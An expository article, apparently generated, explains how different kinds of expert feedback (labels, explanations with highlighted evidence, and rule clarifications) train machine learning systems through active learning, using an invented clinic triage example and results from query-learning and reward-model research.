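# Labels, explanations and rule clarifications: how different kinds of expert guidance train AI systems

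## What it means to treat a human expert as an oracle

In machine learning, an oracle is the person or thing that answers a learning system's queries during training. Very often it is a human expert, such as a radiologist who reads scans or a linguist who transcribes speech. The expert can give a label, which is a verdict on one case, an explanation, which gives the reasons for that verdict, or a rule clarification, which settles how the system should treat a whole class of cases. These answers take different amounts of the expert's time, and they differ in how they train the system and how they fail.

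### A learner, a pool of cases and a limited budget

The setting comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model in training chooses which cases to ask about. The model starts with a few labeled cases and a large pool of unlabeled ones. It picks a case from the pool, queries the oracle about it, adds the answer to its training data, updates itself and picks again. In practice the loop stops when the money or the expert's time runs out. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, remarks that in his experience these limits are reached well before any stopping point the model could compute.

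Cases are usually easy to collect, but labeling them can take a lot of an expert's time. Settles cites figures showing that a trained linguist needs about ten minutes to mark the words in one minute of recorded speech, and nearly seven hours to mark the phonemes (the individual sounds). Picking out the people, organizations and relations in a simple news story can take half an hour or more. Similar work on biomedical text, such as marking genes and diseases, usually requires biologists with doctorates.

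In an invented example, a clinic wants software that sorts patients' messages into urgent and not urgent. It has 50,000 old messages and an experienced nurse who can spare two hours a week to answer the software's questions. If each message takes her thirty seconds, she can label 240 a week, and labeling all of them would take about four years. The clinic therefore has to decide which messages to show her and what to ask about them. Research has concentrated on which cases to show. As Settles observes, most work in active learning assumes that a learner being trained to label documents will ask for document labels.

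### Where the word comes from

The term goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) imagined a computing machine with access to an unspecified means of solving a class of mathematical problems, "a kind of oracle as it were". The machine follows its table of instructions until it enters one special state, where the oracle decides whether a given formula has a certain property. The machine then continues along one of two paths, depending on the answer. Turing declined to describe the oracle further, except to say that it "cannot be a machine".

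Turing's oracle is right by definition and answers in a single step, whereas a human expert, such as a nurse, makes mistakes, costs money and may disagree with an equally competent colleague. Margatina and Aletras (2023) point out in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that running active learning with live annotators is laborious and expensive. Many experiments therefore simulate the expert. Researchers take a labeled dataset, treat it as unlabeled and reveal each label when the learner requests it. This simulated expert is closer to Turing's oracle than to a nurse. Simulation also favors research on labels, because a dataset can return stored labels but not reasons that nobody wrote down or rulings on questions that nobody had asked.

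### Asking about a case and asking about a hypothesis

Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, worked out how much different kinds of question help a learner. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), the learner has to identify an unknown target set within a universe of possible cases. In the clinic's example, the universe is all possible messages and the target is the urgent ones. The learner has a stock of hypotheses, each a candidate for the target set, and "a fixed set of oracles" that answer particular kinds of question. Angluin defined six kinds. The clinic versions in the last column are invented.

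| Query | What the learner asks | Version for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is this case in the target set? | Is this message urgent? |
| Equivalence | Is my hypothesis exactly the target set? | Are the urgent messages exactly those that mention chest pain? |
| Subset | Does everything in this set belong to the target? | Is every message about new chest pain urgent? |
| Superset | Does this set contain the whole target? | Does every urgent message mention pain? |
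| Disjointness | Do this set and the target have no case in common? | Is it true that no request for a repeat prescription is urgent? |
| Exhaustiveness | Do this set and the target together cover every case? | Is every message that is not about billing urgent? |

The answer to a membership query is just yes or no. For the other five types of query, a "no" comes with a counterexample, a specific case that proves the learner wrong.

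Angluin illustrates the difference between membership and equivalence queries with poker, where the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents two actual hands, say a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the oracle answers no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The oracle again answers no, but adds a counterexample. This could be the twos against the jacks, which fit the description but lose, or a hand with nothing better than a queen against one with nothing better than a jack, which wins without fitting the description.

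The kind of question can matter more than the number of questions. Suppose the target is one hidden string among the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits. A learner restricted to membership, equivalence, subset and disjointness queries may need 1,023 queries, because in the worst case each answer rules out only one candidate. A single superset query is enough, because the learner can propose any string and, if the guess is wrong, the counterexample must be the hidden string.

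Questions about cases and questions about hypotheses also work well together. Suppose a message is urgent when it meets any one condition on a list, each condition requires certain features to be present, and no feature counts against urgency. (Logicians call this a monotone formula in disjunctive normal form.) The learner starts with an empty list and asks whether it is correct. The nurse says no and produces an urgent message that the list misses, perhaps from a man over sixty who wrote at night about new chest pain. The learner then removes one feature at a time, asking whether the message would still be urgent if he had written in the morning, if he were thirty, or if the pain were old. If the verdict stays the same without a feature, the learner discards that feature. The learner adds what remains, new chest pain, to the list and asks again whether the list is correct.

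For a list of *m* conditions over *n* features, Angluin proved that this procedure needs at most *m* + 1 equivalence queries and *m* × *n* membership queries. With 3 conditions and 20 features, that is 4 questions about the whole list and 60 about single messages. These limits depend on the nurse supplying counterexamples. If she answers questions about the list with only yes or no, some lists of 11 conditions over 20 features can take any learner at least 1,023 queries, compared with at most 232 when she supplies counterexamples. Angluin's later *Queries Revisited* (2001) sketches general results on how many membership and equivalence queries different classes of concept require.

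A person may be unable to judge some of the messages in this procedure, because the learner makes some of them up and made-up cases can be meaningless. Settles describes an experiment by Lang and Baum in which a neural network learning to read handwriting composed its own queries, and many of the images it showed people were unrecognizable hybrids of several characters. This is one reason practical systems draw their questions from a pool of real cases.

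An equivalence query is even harder for a person to answer. Angluin doubted that a domain expert could answer one correctly and proposed a substitute, in which the learner draws cases at random, has the oracle classify them and compares the results with the hypothesis. If they all agree, the learner proceeds as though the expert had said yes. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than one message in twenty will pass a check against sixty random messages less than 5 percent of the time, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. However, the expert has to provide sixty labels instead of one answer. Settles sees few practical uses for equivalence queries, because an expert who could describe the concept exactly could write the program by hand, without machine learning.

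In a subset query, the system asks the expert whether a rule holds for a whole class of cases, which is more than a single case but less than the full hypothesis. The nurse may be unable to confirm a complete theory of urgency but still know whether all new chest pain is urgent. Angluin saw a practical appeal in such questions, because a system learning about tumors would have trouble producing a simulated X-ray with exactly the features in question, and asking in a higher-level descriptive language might be more reasonable.

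None of the six query types covered explanations. In her closing remarks, Angluin mentioned another type, the "request for a hint", which she had introduced elsewhere to model a partial explanation of how a conclusion follows from its premises. She named formal models of the "explanations" or "reasons" that a human expert might give as an important area of research.

### Label, explanation and rule clarification

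Suppose that a message in the clinic's pool reads: "I've had a tightness in my chest since this morning." The software can get three sorts of help with it from the nurse. (The medical content is as invented as the clinic.)

The expert labels this message "urgent" without giving a reason, so the software has to infer what made it urgent, which could be the mention of the chest, the morning, the word "tightness" or something else.

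Her explanation is "because the chest pain is new". It identifies the part of this message that decided the verdict and implies that the software should give less weight to the rest.

A rule clarification answers a question about the instruction itself. The clinic has told the software to flag chest pain, and the software queries the nurse about whether chest pain that has lasted a month counts. The question need not concern a particular message, and her answer applies to every message of that description, including those that patients have not yet written. She needs to answer carefully, because a bare "no" could mean that month-old chest pain is never urgent, or only that it is not always urgent. Ordinary speech does not distinguish these meanings, but Angluin's scheme treats the first as a "yes" to a disjointness query and the second as a "no" to a subset query.

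An explanation and a rule can look alike, since both are general statements about chest pain, but an explanation accounts for one case, while a rule also commits the expert on cases she has not seen. The test is whether she could decide differently on another case that fits her words but differs in other respects, without taking anything back. For example, a second patient might also have new chest pain, but it began when he strained a muscle lifting boxes and he feels it only when he presses on the spot. A nurse who had said "because the chest pain is new" could consistently mark his message not urgent, because newness was what mattered in the first message and something else outweighs it in the second. A nurse who had said "all new chest pain is urgent" would have to withdraw or amend her statement.

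Explanations can teach a learner about more than the case being explained because every reason is a little general. If newness made one message urgent, it should presumably count toward urgency in the next, though it may not decide the label. An explanation therefore gives the learner grounds to expect a certain label on similar cases, whereas a correct rule justifies assigning the label without asking the expert.

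The answer "urgent, because all new chest pain is urgent" explains the verdict by bringing the message under a general statement. By the test it is also a rule, since the nurse cannot now call the strained muscle not urgent without contradicting herself. The software should store the answer both as a label on this message and as a rule for others. It would be wise to confirm the rule first, because people say "all" loosely. "Does that include a strained muscle?" is quick to ask, and if the nurse says no, she has replaced a careless rule with a more accurate one. Software that mistakes an explanation for a rule will flag every strained muscle, while the opposite mistake will make it keep asking the nurse about messages she has already settled.

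*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between feedback on something a person has observed and feedback on something hypothetical. This is one of nine dimensions it uses to classify feedback, based on a survey of 141 papers. Ratings and comparisons concern what the person has observed, while general rules and scenarios that could occur but haven't are hypothetical. In the paper's running example of a household robot, "You made the carpet wet when placing the mop over it" describes an event, while an instruction to keep off the carpet whenever it is carrying a mop covers future occasions.

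An expert can also guide the software through demonstrations and corrections. In a demonstration, she does the task herself, as when the nurse writes a reply to a patient for the software to imitate. In a correction, she changes something the software has already done, as when she rewrites its draft.

### Why the choice matters now

Experts and hired annotators used to label cases by reading them one by one, so a project that wanted more labels had to pay for more hours. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that many projects have already replaced human annotators with language models. In these projects, the expert's knowledge reaches the model through a codebook, a written set of label definitions, examples and boundaries.

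One project they describe used language models to label 3.3 million paragraphs of Chinese government policy. The codebook took three experts three months to refine. Every week, they labeled a batch of some 500 paragraphs without consulting one another, then went over the cases where they differed and revised the rules. At that pace they would have read roughly 6,500 paragraphs, or about one in every 500 that the models went on to label. The experts' knowledge could affect the rest only through guidance general enough to apply to them.

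Expert time therefore goes increasingly to the cases that models find hard. He and colleagues call this time "valuable and limited", so they have several language models label the same material and let experts concentrate on the cases where the models disagree most. In one of their methods, experts answer questions about reusable decision rules, and in another they label individual cases and give their reasons. Outside research, start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A company that pays a lawyer or an accountant by the hour must decide, as the clinic does with its nurse, whether to use the next few minutes for another verdict, the reasons for the last one or a ruling that covers a whole class of cases.

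## Label requests: what a verdict on one case tells the learner

A label is the easiest of the three kinds of answer to turn into a training signal. Suppose the clinic's software gives every word a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and converts the total into an estimated probability *p* that the message is urgent. The nurse then supplies the label *y*, which is 1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent, and the software changes the weight of each word in the message by η(*y* − *p*), where η is a small constant. Statisticians call this model logistic regression. Neural networks have far more weights, but training with labels adjusts them on the same principle.

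If the software gives "I've had a tightness in my chest since this morning" a 0.3 probability of being urgent and the nurse marks it urgent, then with η = 0.1 the weight of every word in the sentence rises by 0.07, "morning" as much as "chest". If the estimate had been 0.95, the same label would have raised each weight by only 0.005. A label therefore changes the model most when the prediction was furthest from the verdict.

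### How much one label can hold

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes are equally likely. A label chosen from *K* options carries at most log₂ *K* bits on average, so a choice among eight categories carries at most three. This limit holds however much the expert knows. A cardiologist's choice between "urgent" and "not urgent" carries at most one bit on average, even if it rests on twenty years of practice.

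Most labels provide less than the maximum information because the learner can often guess the answer. If the software is 90 percent sure of its verdicts, and is right 90 percent of the time, a label provides 0.47 bits on average. At 99 percent, a label provides 0.08 bits, so the nurse would have to label about twelve such messages to provide as much information as one label on a message where the software's guess is 50-50.

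The standard example of how well-chosen questions reduce the number of labels needed has 1,000 ordered cases and one cut-off. Suppose the clinic sorts 1,000 messages about fever by the patient's temperature, from lowest to highest, and the nurse considers every message above a certain point urgent. The cut-off can lie in 1,001 places, counting the two ends. The software first requests a label for the 500th message. If the nurse labels it "urgent", all the later messages are urgent too and 500 places remain; if she labels it "not urgent", 501 remain. Each further label roughly halves the number of places left. Ten labels are always enough if she makes no mistakes, because they can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, places, and the software can infer the other 990 labels.

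With messages picked at random, the software cannot determine the exact cut-off until it has the labels of the two messages on either side of it. That takes 667 labels on average, and 975 for a 95 percent chance of having both. An approximate answer takes fewer labels. Narrowing the doubt to about ten messages takes roughly 200 random labels or seven chosen ones. Dasgupta gives the general form in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. For an error rate of ε, the number of labels a learner needs is proportional to 1/ε if they are random, but only to log(1/ε) if they are chosen.

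### When the saving disappears

Halving works because each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. If the clinic instead sorts messages by days since an operation, and only a short window covering 10 of the 1,000 messages is dangerous, the software has nothing to halve until it finds one urgent message. It may have to check every tenth message, which takes about a hundred labels. If the window covers a single message, the software may need nearly all 1,000 labels. Dasgupta shows that the number of labels needed for this first search grows in inverse proportion to the share of cases in the window. Once the software finds an urgent message, halving quickly locates both ends of the window.

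Adding a second feature can cause the same trouble. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta places cases around a circle and lets a straight line separate the two classes. The line may cut off just one case, and to rule that out the learner has to ask for every label. That is the worst case. If every possible division is equally likely, the average number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, because most lines leave a fair number of cases on each side. For some other kinds of rule, even the average is proportional to the number of cases.

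Errors also reduce the saving, and in simple halving one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error* (2018) finds that the long-run advantage of choosing uncertain cases over random ones is roughly the inverse of the model's final error rate. A final error rate of 1 percent means about a hundredfold saving, within a small constant factor, and 20 percent means about fivefold. On easy tasks, random sampling wastes most labels because the model is already confident about nearly every case.

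### Categories, ratings and comparisons

Labels come in three common forms. A category assigns a case to one of several classes. A rating places the case on a scale, and training reduces the squared difference between the expert's number and the model's. A comparison records which of two cases is better. Language model developers widely use comparisons to train reward models, which learn to score another model's outputs.

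A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual way to learn from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that the expert will prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

With scores of 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73. If the expert prefers the first answer, training raises *r*₁ and lowers *r*₂ slightly. If she prefers the second, training lowers *r*₁ and raises *r*₂ by a larger amount.

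The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change its predictions. Comparisons can therefore teach a model that one reply to a patient is better than another, but not that both are dangerous. Ratings can show that, and a rating on a ten-point scale carries up to 3.3 bits of information, while a comparison carries at most one. Putting ten replies in order takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because there are about 3.6 million possible orders, but only ten ratings if they all differ. However, ratings depend on the expert using the scale consistently, and many researchers assume that people find comparisons easier.

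### Choosing which cases to label

In uncertainty sampling, the learner requests a label for the case whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. For the fever messages, this amounts to halving. In general, though, the model may predict 0.5 either because it has seen too few similar cases or because experienced nurses would split evenly on the case. When nurses would split, another label teaches the model little.

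Training several models on the same labels, each from a different random starting point, helps to distinguish toss-up cases from cases that the existing labels leave unsettled. If all the models predict 0.5, every model rates the case a toss-up, and the learner can skip it. If some predict 0.95 and others 0.05, the models have generalized differently from the same labels, and the expert's verdict will be evidence against some of them. This takes more computing time than training one model.

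For a reward model, the learner has to choose pairs of answers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight ways of doing this. The most successful came from the classical statistics of experimental design and uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a set of data fixes a model's weights. For a batch of pairs it is

*I* = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) *d d*ᵀ

where *p* is the predicted probability that the expert will prefer the first answer and *d* is the list of differences between the two answers' features. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest for close contests. As Shen and colleagues put it, a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer reveals little about either player. The other factor favors pairs that differ a lot. The learner picks the batch for which the determinant of *I* is largest, which also favors variety, since pairs that all differ in the same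 way add little to it.

They tested the eight methods on answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, selecting 125 to 1,000 pairs per round. Reward models trained on the determinant method's choices ranked new answers more accurately with the same number of labels, and their results varied less between runs. Uncertainty sampling alone and picking the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality both did worse. However, the labels came from existing reward models, not people.

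Later results are mixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) drew answers from 30 language models and had another language model judge them. Picking the pairs with the largest plausible gap in quality raised a reward model's benchmark score by 0.339, against 0.278 for random pairs. A similar method had done poorly for Shen and colleagues. Picking the most uncertain pairs raised the score by 0.297, a difference from random pairs that they treat as noise. When they used the pairs to fine-tune a language model directly, the most uncertain pairs did worse than random ones. They argue that a pair of similarly good answers gives a noisier signal than a clear winner and loser. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used direct fine-tuning, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and found almost no gain over random pairs from a method that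 combined uncertain prompts with large gaps, although each cycle took about twenty times as long.

All these experiments used machine-made labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test that used many people's preferences about recorded behavior in simulated control tasks. None of the methods it compared did better with pairs the method selected than with random pairs. This is only one test, and the labels came from a crowd rather than a single careful expert, but it is a reason to be cautious about savings measured with a simulated oracle.

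### Six kinds of feedback in one experiment

Even when cases are well chosen, a label may not be the best thing to ask for. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on ratings, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback. They used ten simulated environments: six in which bodies learn to run, hop or swim, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic. The researchers generated the feedback from each environment's true reward function, which they hid from the learner.

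| Feedback | What the simulated expert supplied | What the reward model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behavior | Match the score |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches | Score the better one higher |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behavior | Score it above random behavior |
| Correction | A better version of a given stretch | Score it above the original |
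| Description | A value for a group of similar situations and actions | Match the value |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Score the better group higher |

Each dataset held about 10,000 items of one kind, and a stretch lasted up to 50 steps. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, trained an agent to maximize that model's reward, and then measured the agent's performance by the true reward.

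All six kinds of feedback could train capable agents, and in three environments agents trained on some of them matched the expert. The two descriptive kinds generally did best, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no general advantage, but they lost less performance than ratings and descriptions when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than the average single kind in a walking task.

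In one environment, the reward model tracked the true reward closely, but the agent trained on it fell short. In another, agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models tracked the true reward poorly. A reward model's accuracy on stored cases is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful a kind of feedback is.

Descriptions succeeded, but each one covers a whole group of situations, which makes it more like a rule clarification than a label. The simulated expert gave the group's exact average reward, a number that no person could supply, and did so for 10,000 groups that together covered all the recorded behavior. Equal numbers of items therefore did not provide equal information or require equal work from a human expert. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

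### Which feature earned the label

Descriptions had another advantage over ratings, because each one concerned a single kind of step. A rating covered up to 50 steps, and the reward model only had to make its scores for those steps add up to the rating. For a rating of 8 over 50 steps, it could give every step 0.16, or give one step 8 and the rest 0, and fit the rating equally well. Working out which parts of a case deserve credit for a verdict is called credit assignment, and its difficulty is the main limit on what labels can teach.

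The clinic's software has this problem with a single message. It gave "morning" as much weight as "chest", though only the chest pain mattered to the nurse. More labels usually correct this, because non-urgent messages that mention the morning lower the weight of "morning". But suppose that, in the labeled messages, every patient with chest pain wrote "this morning" and nobody else did. A model that relies on "morning" then fits every label as well as one that relies on "chest", and more messages of the same sort will not show which model is right. The error appears only when a message breaks the pattern, such as one from a patient whose chest has hurt since last night.

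The number of possible reasons for a verdict grows quickly with the number of features. If an urgent message has ten features, any combination of them could have made it urgent, which gives 1,024 candidates. A yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit of information, so if all the candidates are equally likely, the learner needs about ten more verdicts to find the right one, on messages that separate the features. Disagreement among several models can find such messages. If one model relies on "chest" and another on "morning", they will disagree about a patient who ran out of tablets this morning, and the learner will request a label from the nurse. But if every model relies on "morning", they will all be confident in the wrong answer, and the learner will not request a label.

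### Cases that the learner makes up

If the pool has no message that separates two features, the learner can write one. Angluin's procedure for learning lists of conditions does this by removing one feature at a time. Baum and Lang applied a related idea to neural networks in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. Credit assignment is especially hard in these networks because no example shows what the units inside should do. Their method takes one example from each class and searches for the boundary between them by halving, much as with the fever messages, but each midpoint is a new, artificial case.

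The query method worked well when another neural network answered the queries. It could learn functions far more complicated than the small networks for which Baum had proved that it would work. For comparison, Baum and Lang trained networks in the ordinary way, on labeled examples alone. On the larger problems, those networks still classified only about 90 percent of the training data correctly after 150 hours of computing.

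In their 1992 handwriting experiment, Lang and Baum tried the same method with people answering the queries, which included unrecognizable hybrids of characters. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed. The method needed exact verdicts at the boundary between two classes, but psychological studies cited by Angluin and colleagues found that people are usually inconsistent about where a concept's boundary lies.

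Drawing queries from a pool of real cases gets rid of the blurs, but uncertainty sampling still picks the cases closest to the boundary. Angluin and colleagues proposed letting the oracle answer "I don't know" and allowing the finished model to classify those cases either way, because if a person cannot tell, they argued, the model's answer does not matter. That is reasonable for a blur between a 5 and a 7, but a borderline message from a patient still has to go into one queue or the other.

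## Marked evidence: explanations that point to the part of a case that mattered

A learner needs many labeled cases to work out which features determine the label, but an expert who has just read a case usually knows which part mattered and can mark it. If the nurse underlines "tightness in my chest", the software can learn that "morning" was irrelevant without seeing a patient whose chest has hurt since last night. Ordinary training uses only the label, so the software needs another way to update its weights from the underlining.

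### Deleting the evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, found a simple way to train a classifier with marked evidence. They worked with 2,000 film reviews, half of them favorable. An annotator highlighted phrases, called rationales, that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, such as "the romance was enchanting". For each rationale, the software made a contrast example, which is a copy of the review without that phrase. The copy of a favorable review may still be favorable, because other praise remains, but it contains less evidence, so the classifier should be less sure of it than of the original.

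Their classifier was a support vector machine, which adds up word weights much as the clinic's software does. The sign of the total gives the verdict, and its size gives the confidence. Let *w* be the weights, *x* the words in a review, *v* the words left after the deletion, and *y* the label, which is +1 for favorable and −1 for unfavorable. Ordinary training requires

*y*(*w*·*x*) ≥ 1

so that each training review falls on the correct side with room to spare. Each rationale adds a second constraint:

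*y*(*w*·*x* − *w*·*v*) ≥ μ

Here μ is the minimum amount by which the original's score must exceed the copy's. The two texts differ only in the deleted phrase, so the difference in their scores is the combined weight of the deleted words. The constraint requires this combined weight to be at least μ and lets the learner divide it among the words.

In the clinic example, suppose one model gives "chest" a weight of 1.2 and every other word zero, while a second model gives the 1.2 to "morning" instead. Both give the message a score of 1.2, so both satisfy the first constraint. The nurse highlights "tightness in my chest", and μ is 0.5. Deleting the phrase lowers the first model's score from 1.2 to 0, which is more than the required 0.5. The second model's score stays at 1.2, so it violates the constraint.

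The learner can violate the constraints from labels and highlights, but each violation adds a penalty. Training minimizes the sum of these penalties and the size of the weights. The penalty for ignoring a highlight can be smaller than the penalty for getting a label wrong, so the rest of the data can override a careless highlight.

With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting rationales in only half the reviews gave 91.7 percent. With 800 training reviews, half of them highlighted, the classifier reached 89.2 percent, slightly more than with 1,600 reviews and labels alone. But highlighting roughly doubled the time most annotators spent on a review.

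A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on whole reviews, and even worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. The unhighlighted text evidently contains many weak clues that an annotator would not bother to mark.

One of the three authors supplied all the rationales used for training and knew the correct verdicts when marking them. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) therefore had other annotators each mark the same 100 reviews. On a test set of 200 reviews, where one percentage point is only two reviews, contrast examples raised accuracy by one or two points with three new annotators' data and by three points with the original annotator's.

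A second method gained three to six points over its own baseline. It looks for word weights that make both the annotator's labels and the annotator's highlights likely. It also learns the annotator's habits, such as ending a highlight at a punctuation mark, so it does not have to treat every highlighted word as evidence. Zaidan and Eisner had to limit the influence of the highlights because accuracy fell when they counted in full. The 100 reviews had 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each either highlighted or not.

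### Naming the difference between two cases

Sometimes it is easier to say what rules out a particular mistake than what proves the right answer. Stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse, but they don't prove that an animal is a zebra, because other animals have them too. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a form of training based on such differences.

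Each round starts with a new case, such as a seahorse. The learner predicts "mammal" and justifies this by citing an earlier case with that label, a horse. If the prediction were right, the teacher would give no feedback. Since it is wrong, she gives the correct label, "fish", and points out that the seahorse lives in water, a feature the horse lacks. Some mammals live in water too, but the feature only has to separate animals like the seahorse from animals like the horse.

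The learner builds rules from these answers. Dasgupta and colleagues ran it on a dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, described by 21 yes-or-no features. The first animal was a frog, so "amphibian" became the default prediction. This was wrong for a worm, whose class is "other", and the teacher gave its lack of a backbone as the distinguishing feature. The learner added a rule that animals without a backbone are "other". It then applied this rule to a termite, citing the worm. The teacher corrected the class to "insect" and pointed to the termite's six legs, so the learner narrowed the rule to animals with neither a backbone nor six legs. It made 14 mistakes before it had learned the task. The teacher was a program that picked distinguishing features at random, and a person might have chosen better ones.

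The learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the teacher thinks of the animals as *m* groups, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. Each mistake adds one condition to one rule. There are at most *m* rules, because no two rules stand for the same group. Each rule has at most *m* conditions, because every condition after the first excludes at least one more group. The learner therefore makes at most *m*² mistakes. With 10 groups, the limit is 100, whether the animals have twenty features or twenty million, because the learner uses only features the teacher has named. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proved that any algorithm must make on the order of *m*² mistakes in the worst case.

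The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the groups and the teacher. All the animals in a group must have the same label, and a single feature must separate any two groups with different labels. The teacher sees only two animals, but she must name a feature that every member of one group has and every member of the other lacks, and she must never make a mistake. Her answer is therefore closer to a rule than to an explanation, because "lives in water" is a claim about every animal in both groups, including those she has not seen. A nurse who says that one patient's pain is new and another's is old may not mean to make a claim about every patient in their groups.

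A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the work, objected that the method seemed to shift all the work of building the model to the user. After Dasgupta and colleagues replied, the reviewer still found the algorithm too passive but accepted that this feedback is not much harder to give than a label.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) removed the assumption about groups. It describes a teacher by the label she would give each case and the feature she would name for each pair of cases with different labels. The learner starts with a class of possible teachers, any of whom might be the real one. For every such class, the paper defines a number called the DFF dimension, which equals the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee.

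One example shows how many mistakes an explanation can prevent. Every case has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and one of them, unknown to the learner, decides the label. With labels alone, an adversary who picks the cases can make the learner wrong every time. With feature feedback, the learner makes only one mistake, because the teacher then names the feature that decides the label. This is an extreme example, since a single explanation reveals the whole rule.

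Bar Oz and colleagues also found that a teacher's wrong answers can add many more mistakes here than in learning from labels. Suppose a learner can guarantee at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher. If the teacher gives a wrong label or feature in up to *k* rounds, the learner can still guarantee at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes by starting again whenever it exceeds *d* mistakes. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 3, that is 43 mistakes, and for some classes of teacher no learner can guarantee fewer than 35. One wrong explanation can therefore add about as many mistakes as learning the task again. With labels alone, when many labels are wrong, each adds only about one mistake. The original model with groups falls in between, because *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives an algorithm that makes at most about *m* extra mistakes for each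 faulty round.

### Correcting the reason for a right answer

In discriminative feature feedback, the teacher explains only wrong predictions. If every chest-pain message in the clinic's pool mentions the morning, software that relies on "morning" will get them all right, so she will never correct it. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning to address this. The learner picks a case, makes a prediction and shows the expert which parts of the case it relied on. If the prediction is wrong, she corrects the label. If it is right for the wrong reason, she marks the parts that should not have counted.

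Teso and Kersting found the parts that mattered with LIME, a program that alters a case many times, records how the model's predictions change and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. They then turned each correction into new training cases. If the nurse crosses out "morning", the software can copy the message with "last night" or "Tuesday" in its place and label every copy urgent. These copies separate features much as Angluin's made-up cases do, but the nurse does not have to judge them, so it matters less if some read oddly.

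Teso and Kersting trained a neural network on small pictures of clothing, each with a patch of pixels in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, the network got 98 percent of the training pictures right and 48 percent of the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomized patch raised test accuracy to 82 percent, and adding five copies of each raised it to 86 percent. These figures show what ideal corrections can achieve, because a simulated expert had marked the patch perfectly in every training picture.

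Some evidence also comes from real people. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes a study in which crowd workers saw explanations of ten predictions by a text classifier and picked out words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier worked better on new text after each round.

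People can also judge a learner better when they see its reasons. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical predictions, which were correct by the end. When the students saw only the predictions, 35 percent believed the system had learned the correct rule. That share rose to 65 percent when they also saw reasons that became correct, and fell to 12 percent when the reasons did not become correct.

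Whether corrections work depends on the model's design. In another test, two rules fitted every training picture, so the labels could not show which one the researchers wanted. Corrections steered a model toward the chosen rule when it was designed to use few features. They had little effect on a standard model, which could satisfy them while still using both rules.

### Marking what to use or what to ignore

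An expert can mark the parts of a case that the model should use or the parts it should ignore. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared the two approaches on the same kind of clothing pictures. In one dataset the patches were in random corners, and in the other each type of clothing had its patch in a fixed place. The table shows how well the area the model relied on overlapped with the clothing, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and how many test pictures the model classified correctly.

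| Patches | Measure | Labels only | Clothing marked | Patch marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corner | Overlap with clothing | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Random corner | Accuracy | 87.65% | 85.20% | 85.53% |
| Fixed place for each type | Overlap with clothing | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Fixed place for each type | Accuracy | 88.00% | 84.50% | 86.21% |

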